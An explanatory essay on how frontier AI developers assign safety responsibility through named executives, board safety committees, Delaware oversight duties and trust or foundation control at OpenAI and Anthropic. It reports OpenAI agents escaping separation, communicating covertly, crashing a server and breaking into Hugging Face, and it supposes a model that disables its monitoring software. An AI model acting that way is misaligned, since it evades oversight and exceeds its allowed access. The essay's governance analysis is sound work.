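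Under another part of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, regulators can make the chief executive and finance chief repay bonuses and profits on shares from the year after the false report, regardless of what they knew. In 2011, Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although regulators had not accused him of any part in the fraud. Repayment is a milder penalty than prison, but it is far easier to impose, and it gives executives a reason to look for bad news.

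Researchers disagree about how much the certifications achieved. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Act, companies did less to make their profits look better through accounting choices. But they did more of it through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act changed many things at once, so these shifts cannot be attributed to the certifications alone. At an AI company, an executive might similarly certify the tests on the official list while letting risk build up in areas the list leaves out.

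A safety certificate would also be harder to judge than a financial one, because accountants have detailed standards for fair accounts, while experts still argue about whether a given test shows that a model is safe. An AI executive could more honestly certify the process, stating which tests took place, what the results were, which weaknesses remain, and that nobody withheld a finding from the board.

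### A one-page map for releasing a model

The responsibility map below puts these pieces together for an invented developer that is about to release a model. The people in it are invented too.

| Step | Who answers | Power | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ruth Hale, head of research | Stop a run; spend computing power on monitoring | Safety argument signed before the run; log of alerts |
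| Testing for dangerous abilities | Joe Marsh, head of evaluations | Demand more time or access to the model | Full results, with the limits of each test |
| Rating the risk | Ana Duarte, chief risk officer | Decide which threshold the model has crossed | Written ruling, with any dissent attached |
| Safeguards | Priya Nair, head of safeguards | Withhold sign-off; order repairs | Attempts to bypass each safeguard; known weaknesses |
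| Launch | Daniel Frost, chief executive | Approve, delay or refuse; overrule the others in writing | Signed decision, with reasons and the risk accepted |
| After launch | Tom Beck, head of operations | Restrict or withdraw the model at once | Incident register, with times and actions |

The signed safety argument in the first row is close to an OpenAI proposal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

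Suppose the launch is on Thursday. On Tuesday, testers get past the biology safeguard in 6 of 200 attempts, and Nair withholds sign-off. A competitor is releasing a model on Friday, and the sales team has already told customers the date. Frost can still launch, but he has to overrule Nair in writing, and a copy goes to the board committee the same day. He might instead release the model to a small group of vetted customers while Nair's team repairs the safeguard and Marsh's team tests it again.

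If someone later misuses the model, an investigator can start with the map of responsibilities. Frost has a good defence if he read the results, asked how serious the bypass was and limited access until the repair worked, but a poor one if he signed on Wednesday night without opening the report. Nair is safe in either case if she reported what she knew. Had responsibility been assigned less clearly, she would probably have been the first to be dismissed.

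The page naming the responsible executives needs a few rules. Each person has a deputy, so a holiday doesn't leave a gap. Anyone who leaves writes a handover note listing open problems, as British banks already expect of departing senior managers. The company dates every version of the page and keeps the old ones. These rules matter because unfinished problems are easy to lose in a reorganisation, and OpenAI's head of safety and its head of preparedness both left their posts in the same summer.

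Noon, who advises British boards, often finds AI policies and listed risks with no named owner, and scheduled reviews that produce no real discussion. A map showing who is responsible for each policy and risk fixes the first problem. It can't make people hold a serious discussion, but a written reason for every override makes it easier to notice when they haven't.

### Objections to naming one person

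The most common objection is that companies will choose a scapegoat. The TSB case gives this objection some support, because regulators fined one technology executive and no other individual, although a failed migration on that scale involved many senior people. The best protection is to give the duty to whoever controls the budget and the launch date, usually the chief executive or someone just below. Requiring the company to record refused requests for staff or computing power would also help. A company could still blame the wrong person in public, but these measures would make the blame easier to contest.

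Some people fear the opposite problem, an executive who blocks everything. The incentives favor blocking, because people notice a disaster after a launch but rarely notice the benefits they missed because of a delay. The reasonable-steps test reduces this pressure by protecting executives whose careful decisions turn out badly. It also produces paperwork, since executives want proof that they were careful. In July 2025, the British government proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping its central principle. For a frontier developer racing its rivals, a little more caution at the top is probably worth some delay, but not if the executive spends the extra time collecting signatures.

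Good candidates might also refuse a job that makes them personally answerable for safety decisions. Few people understand frontier models well enough to do it, and most of them could earn as much elsewhere without the personal risk. British banks have kept filling senior posts that carry similar risk for a decade, but they pay well and have more candidates to choose from. If every qualified candidate turns down a safety post because it comes with no power to delay a launch, the company should add that power before it raises the salary.

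The hardest objection is that some decisions are too collective to assign, since nobody can trace a model's dangerous ability to a single choice. A named executive can still be responsible for making sure that someone looked for the danger, reported it and acted on the report, though this doesn't solve the problem of tracing the ability itself to one of many hands. If everyone with an assigned responsibility met it and the model still caused harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, no individual would deserve punishment, but the company would still have to answer for the harm.

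## Board committees with power over safety decisions

In the invented launch, Daniel Frost could overrule the head of safeguards, but the board committee received a copy of his reasons the same day. The copy matters only if the directors understand it, know what else to ask for and can stop the launch.

A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety and receive reports on it. Boards use committees because the full board meets only a few times a year and spends much of that time on finances, pay and strategy. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee or limit the committee to giving advice.

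### What a committee needs

Directors who work for the chief executive are badly placed to refuse a launch the chief executive wants. OpenAI's first safety committee, formed in May 2024, had this flaw. Bajwa and Sriram reported for Reuters at the time that Sam Altman would help lead it and that the chief scientist and the head of security would also be members. Altman would have been reviewing his own decisions, and two of his colleagues would have had to object in front of him. Financial ties can also weaken a director's independence, though less visibly, for instance when the director's own company depends on the developer's models.

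Independent directors also need to understand the evidence. Suppose testers got past a safeguard in 2 of 200 attempts. A director with no technical background may take this to mean that the safeguard works 99% of the time, while one who knows the field will ask whether the two successful methods work every time, because a user who finds a reliable bypass can repeat it and share it. But many of the people who know enough to ask this have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or have close friends there. A committee probably needs only one or two of them, provided the other members are willing to question both the experts and management.

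A safety committee needs direct access to auditors and staff, or it will depend on the chief executive's office for information about the company. Audit committees offer a model. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed US company hires, pays and oversees the external auditor. It can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and it must have a procedure for employees to complain anonymously about the accounts. The Act does not create equivalent arrangements for safety tests.

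Directors with good access can still miss events they don't know to ask about. Management therefore needs a duty to report, with a written list of events that trigger it and a deadline for each. Without this duty, an executive can keep the committee uninformed without lying.

Finally, the committee needs the power to stop a release, which the company can word as a veto or as an approval right. Under a veto, a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects, so directors who are too busy or uninformed to object have in effect agreed. An approval right is slower but much stronger, because nothing ships until the committee says yes and management has to bring the evidence to the directors. OpenAI gave its first committee neither power and asked it only to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

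### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI rebuilt its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Sam Altman left, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a launch.

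OpenAI could still have changed those rules by itself. It lost some of that freedom in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have opposed the deal. They agreed not to, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI includes these terms:

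- The committee belongs to the foundation's board, outside the company it oversees.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract between the foundation and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
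- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board only, but can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive.

The most valuable power on the list is the power to overrule the safety framework's thresholds. A committee that could only check whether management had followed the framework would have to approve a dangerous model if the framework was badly written. OpenAI's committee can refuse approval because it thinks the company set the wrong thresholds.

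Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker" and says the state will get advance notice of significant changes in governance. California must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI therefore can't secretly take away the committee's powers, but nobody outside the company can make the committee use them.

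Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, says in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. How active is hard for outsiders to tell, because OpenAI has never published the contract containing the approval right or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitor the restructuring. It is also unclear whether the committee can halt training. It oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, so it can presumably demand changes during a training run, but a release is the only thing the memorandum mentions halting.

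### Kolter, Christiano and the overlapping boards

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they owe duties to investors on everything except safety and security. They have to switch between the two roles, sometimes in the same week. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director without a seat on both boards.

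Paul Christiano became the second. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano ran OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and then worked on model testing for the US government. He keeps his government post as a senior technical adviser but will take no part there in model evaluations or in any matter involving OpenAI.

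Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee's expertise and gives it a member who has publicly criticized OpenAI's handling of risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that these were subjective guesses. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that his decision to join was not an endorsement and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

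If the committee's 2024 members all still serve, Kolter and Christiano are two of its five members, and the directors who sit on both boards can outvote them. Delaware and California also required that, within a year, one director besides Kolter serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano meets Delaware's requirement. California's refers to "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which could strictly mean someone already on the board when OpenAI signed.

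### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more data before its final review also delayed a model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

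This is more than any other developer's directors have publicly reported doing. Management's lack of resistance may mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know which models were delayed, for how long or why.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, held back certain larger runs until late August, and delayed parts of Astra's release. It announced these steps without indicating whether the committee had asked for any of them.

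The Hugging Face episode is the more troubling test because the important decisions came before anyone proposed a release. Not For Private Gain's chronology, drawn from OpenAI's disclosures, begins on 12 May, when AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began communicating on an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

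The whole sequence took about nine weeks, so a committee that met quarterly could have met before it started and not again until it was over. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors heard about the earlier escapes. A spokesperson told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). That is an appropriate role for the committee, but an awkward one if the review has to consider whether the committee itself should have known.

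### Board oversight at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's safety policy assigns oversight to the whole board. The directors can approve or reject only risk reports that rely heavily on what competitors are doing. Otherwise, management just informs them. The policy has no equivalent of the OpenAI committee's power to halt a model that has met the company's thresholds.

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the full board and its Audit and Compliance Committee share oversight of AI risks. In 2024, a shareholder proposed adding AI to the committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. Almost any proposal the board opposes will fail, because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Google DeepMind's safety council is made up of company insiders, so it can't substitute for independent directors.

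Meta's Frontier AI Framework leaves release decisions to senior management, but the company already has a strong board committee for privacy. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission penalised Facebook, as Meta was then called, for breaking an earlier privacy order, and made it create an independent privacy committee of the board. An outside assessor reports to that committee every quarter. The committee must approve the appointment of the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg can't dismiss an officer for reporting problems to the board. Meta could use the same design for AI safety.

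The 2025 framework that SpaceX inherited from xAI relies on "risk owners" among the staff and sets up no safety committee of directors. All four companies have promised an independent committee under the White House accord, which should make their structures more like OpenAI's, at least formally.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

Even if a company publishes little about its board, its directors may have a legal duty to pay attention. In Delaware the duty goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, which included a new compliance committee of directors. He said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information, but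 he also called this type of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways for directors to breach the duty: utterly failing to set up any reporting system, or setting one up and then consciously ignoring its reports. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Showing carelessness or a terrible outcome is not enough.

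For two decades, suits accusing directors of poor oversight mostly failed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived them. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes gave no sign that the directors had heard of them. Blue Bell's lawyers replied that the company followed food regulations and had inspectors in its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board itself had monitored food safety. For a company that only makes ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make a real effort to monitor it themselves.

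An AI developer could easily make Blue Bell's mistake. It might have a detailed safety framework, skilled testers and outside evaluators, yet its directors might never put the results on their agenda.

In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, a far larger company. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and that employee complaints had no way to reach the directors. Managers occasionally mentioned safety to the board when they chose to, but Zurn ruled that this was no substitute for a reporting system the directors controlled. She also let the shareholders pursue the claim that the board had ignored a red flag, because after the first crash it treated the matter largely as a publicity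 problem and a legal risk.

Both rulings let the shareholders' cases go forward on the assumption that their allegations were true, and neither found the directors liable. Both cases then settled. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing had already created a board safety committee, and it also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

The cases suggest that directors of a frontier developer should identify the risks that could destroy the business, give a committee responsibility for them, require management to report on a schedule and immediately in an emergency, and respond when a report is bad. They should also keep minutes. Shareholders usually build these cases from board records, and in the Blue Bell case the evidence was that the minutes showed no board discussion of food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty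 to senior officers within their own areas, so a head of safety who suppresses a warning may also breach it.

The standard for directors is still low. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers used to break into government agencies, sued its directors after a committee had gone more than two years without reporting to the full board on cybersecurity. The court dismissed the case in 2022. It accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but found no bad faith, and it doubted that the duty covers a business danger when the company has broken no law. Until recently, few laws dealt with the testing of models, so directors of AI companies would have had almost complete protection under that reasoning. California's SB 53 now penalises a developer that fails to follow its own published framework. Directors who knowingly let management ignore the framework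 would be tolerating a breach of the law, which is much closer to what the Delaware courts have punished.

### Who can sue, and for whose harm

The duty protects the company. Shareholders bring the case on the company's behalf, after persuading a judge that the directors can't fairly decide whether to sue themselves, and any money recovered goes to the company. The settlement in the Boeing case went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring separate claims against Boeing for their own losses.

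Harm to the public therefore counts only if it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers for the company. This is a serious gap for AI, because a model that helped someone cause a pandemic would do far more damage than its developer could pay for, and shareholders would bear only the small part reflected in the share price.

A public benefit corporation is less accountable to the public than its name suggests. Delaware law gives the people affected by the company no right to sue over its public purpose. Shareholders can sue over how the directors weigh that purpose, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so a fairly small investment fund could now sue if it were willing to spend the money.

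OpenAI's foundation is different because it is a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies the foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore go to court over harm to the public without owning shares. But an attorney general has many other duties and may have to stand for election, so the use of this power depends on who holds the office.

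SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law rather than Delaware law governs its directors' duties. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, that shareholders must hold before suing on the company's behalf. Very few investors hold that much of a company as large as SpaceX.

### Getting past what management shows

A committee can have every power on the list and still be poorly informed about the company. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023, testified in 2026 that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto, covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

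Incidents can go unreported even when executives aren't hiding them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders seem to have sincerely believed that the evaluation could continue. A rule that management must report *serious* incidents would have produced no report, because the people applying it didn't think the incident was serious. Specific events, such as an escape from a test environment, should therefore trigger a report regardless of how serious anyone thinks they are.

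Directors are part-time, and a company can keep them uninformed by sending too many reports as well as too few, so they need staff to read for them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's committee has any staff of its own. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit foundation and the company, about safety researchers at the foundation, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that "ensures safety". Yet under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if they disagree. The committee could ask for three or four analysts with access to test results and incident logs, and the company would have little basis for refusing.

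Analysts on loan from the company would still have careers there to think about. It would be better for the committee to hire its own analysts and set their pay, as Meta's privacy committee controls the position of the compliance officers.

Directors can also check whether the company is labelling its incidents honestly, without reading every ticket. Suppose testers close 300 incident tickets in a quarter, and 10 of them describe a dangerous event as a minor fault. If the committee's analysts pick 30 tickets at random and read the original logs, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the mislabelling continues at that rate and the analysts repeat the check every quarter, they are almost certain to catch a case within a year. The analysts have to draw the random sample themselves, because a manager would pick tickets that were labelled correctly.

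Private meetings with auditors, evaluators and staff would also help, because people are franker when the chief executive is out of the room. Staff already see the committee as somewhere to turn. After OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, among others. Executives may reasonably complain that such meetings let one unhappy employee go over everybody's head. The directors can deal with this by listening to the employee first, then hearing management's answer before they act.

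Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish how the committee learned of each incident, what resources it has, and when and why it has delayed a model. OpenAI could do most of this in the annual public report that the memorandum already requires. Some details would help attackers or competitors, and directors might speak less freely if they expected their words to be published. But a list of delays, with the length of each and a one-sentence reason, would reveal very little sensitive information once the models are on sale.

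## Who appoints and removes the directors

OpenAI's safety committee can refuse to approve a launch, but anyone who can replace its directors can appoint ones who will approve it. A chief executive who controls board elections can do this at the next annual meeting, and directors know that when they decide how hard to push.

At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. A parent organisation can instead hold the right to appoint them, as OpenAI's foundation does. A trust can also own a special share that exists mainly to elect part of the board, as at Anthropic. Ordinary shareholders are a weak safeguard against a dangerous launch because most of them would profit from it. A foundation or trust can have other motives, but someone has to choose its directors or trustees.

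### Anthropic's two sets of electors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, which seven co-founders control through a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share sale, calls the structure "novel".

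The founders' share gives them no claim on profits, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them can't agree, its votes split the way the public's do (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and the share lets them keep control after they do.

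Public shareholders share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but their stock is non-voting.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from shareholder pressure. That helps safety if investors want to rush a launch and the founders don't, but if the founders want to rush it, only the trust's directors are left to stop them.

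According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, so it works mostly through the directors it picks and the advice it gives (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under the charter in force before the share sale, the trust also had a right to advance notice of some actions. One example is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which the trust's directors could then try to prevent (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

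The right to appoint a majority of the board doesn't guarantee that the trust's appointees hold a majority at any given time. The trust began in 2023 with one seat out of five and gained more over time. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May. In early October, loops found his seat still empty, which left the trust's appointees as three of the six sitting directors.

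### Who picks the trustees

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

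The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a director. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that she can serve because Nasdaq exempts companies under a single controller from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. The notice gives management time to argue against a candidate it dislikes, but not the power to veto one.

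Anthropic (2026) says trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, but they can still go to work for the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a similar offer has a reason to avoid conflict with management. Barring trustees from joining the company for two or three years after they leave the trust would remove most of that incentive.

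The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, worries instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. Trustees have to be able to recognise a director who can interpret a biological weapons evaluation, even if they can't interpret one themselves.

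The trustees are also hard to hold to account. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can take careless trustees to court. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). OpenAI's foundation at least has an attorney general to represent the public.

### How the arrangement can change

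For most of the trust's existence, outsiders couldn't tell how easily someone could abolish it. AI Lab Watch complained early on that stockholders could apparently overrule or end the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. The company's charter didn't contain that power, so loops inferred in October that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic made the agreement public later that month. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists it among the documents filed with the prospectus.

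Several groups must now agree before the structure can change. The founders have the most influence, but on Mowshowitz's reading they need the employees' support to overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders get a special class of stock for such decisions. It carries votes only on certain limited matters, and employees lose it if they join a competitor.

Employees are a reasonable choice for this role because they know the company better than any outside investor does, and many joined for its mission. But they also work for the executives, and those with ordinary shares make money when the company does. They would probably defend the trust against a founder who was plainly acting wrongly, though it's harder to predict which side they would take in a dispute over an expensive delay.

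The structure will also change as the founders leave. When their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that nobody can replace the whole board in one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

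Anthropic warns investors about much of this in the prospectus, where a misleading statement could make the company liable. It tells buyers of ordinary shares that they generally can't affect a shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing still played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

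### Counting the votes on a delay

A hypothetical case shows who would prevail if management and the directors appointed by the trust disagreed about a launch. A week before the launch, testers find that a new Anthropic model sometimes disables the software that monitors it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the safeguards are good enough and approve the release. The directors appointed by the trust want to wait eight weeks for a fix and a second round of tests.

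Management only has to inform the board of such a decision, but Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, so the directors can take up the question themselves. Each director has one vote, and the founders' 50.1% gives them no extra votes on the board. Suppose the three directors elected by the general vote want to launch.

| Who is at the table | For delay | For launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
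| All seven directors, with the trust's four united | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Six directors, with one of the trust's seats empty | 3 | 3 | Launch, if the chief executive breaks the tie |
| All seven directors, with one trust appointee siding with the founders | 3 | 4 | Launch |

The second row depends on a rule in the pre-sale charter that let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Without that rule, a tied motion to delay would fail and management's approval would stand, so the model would still launch. An empty seat therefore helps the founders as much as an extra vote would. Zinner notes that appointments to one of the trust's four seats need an additional approval, so a disagreement could keep that seat empty.

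In the third row, the trustees would have a week to remove the director who sided with the founders, appoint someone else and ask for another vote. After that, customers would have the model, and the board would be voting on whether to withdraw it, which is much more to ask of it.

If the trust's directors win 4–3, the founders can't use their shareholder votes to remove any of the four. They could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, but organising that would probably take longer than the eight weeks they were trying to save. The trust's decision therefore stands as long as its seats are full and its appointees vote together. The chief executive could still refuse to carry it out. The board could dismiss him, but that might not last. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, he returned within a week and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

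### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has a simpler arrangement, in which the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Stokel-Walker puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, which would not normally be enough to control a board, but its appointment power comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake. Microsoft held slightly more equity after the 2025 restructuring but can't appoint any directors.

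A foundation board that lost confidence in the company's directors could replace all of them without asking investors, founders or employees. On paper, this power is stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, which has no say over three of the seven seats.

The overlap between the two boards, which included Altman when the restructuring closed, undermines the charity's power to remove the company's directors. If those directors approved a reckless launch, removing them would require largely the same people, acting as charity directors, to conclude that they had failed as company directors. Few boards dismiss themselves, though they do sometimes admit mistakes. Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote on the company's board, could raise the question of removal but couldn't carry the vote alone.

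The foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. The foundation's stake in the company also gives it a financial interest that the trustees lack. If the company's value falls after a long delay, the foundation has less money for its charitable work, so even a director with no shares might hesitate to support one.

The arrangement may change. A critic quoted by Fortune expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable price. They could refuse, but a very large share sale would be waiting on their decision.

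### Companies where the founder holds the votes

Founders control the votes at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, which have no trust or foundation above the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and Elon Musk holds a majority at SpaceX. Page and Brin control Alphabet's votes but no longer run the company day to day. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock.

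Directors at these companies still have legal duties, and a board can vote against its founder. But if four of Meta's seven directors delayed a model over Zuckerberg's objection, he could replace them. Anthropic's founders could not replace four directors who did the same. This is the main practical difference between the two kinds of founder control, and a count of shareholder votes alone would not show it.

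A company with one vote per share and no dominant owner isn't obviously safer, because large investment funds could replace a reckless board but could just as easily replace a cautious one whose delays had hurt the share price.

The Federal Trade Commission's order on Meta's privacy committee offers a partial remedy. It required an independent nominating committee to choose the members and a supermajority of the board to dismiss them. A similar rule could protect a safety committee at any of the three companies while leaving the founders in control of everything else.

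### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The main test of such powers came at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company then too, and investors had no vote on its members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

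On Friday 17 November, those four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair. Legally, they needed only their own majority. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed it.

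The staff had several reasons for threatening to leave. Many admired Altman, and nobody had told them what he had done wrong. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that money at risk. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because the staff could move there together and continue similar work. The directors had legal control of the company, but it might have had almost no employees by the end of the week.

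Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had legal power to remove the old directors, so the directors had to agree to go. In exchange, Altman stayed off the new board at first and accepted an investigation into what had happened.

OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly and did not warn important partners, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined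 the board the day OpenAI released these findings.

Toner later gave a fuller account of the board's reasons, including a claim that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is right, the breakdown in trust and concerns about safety were less separate than the summary suggests, because directors need accurate information about safety to oversee it.

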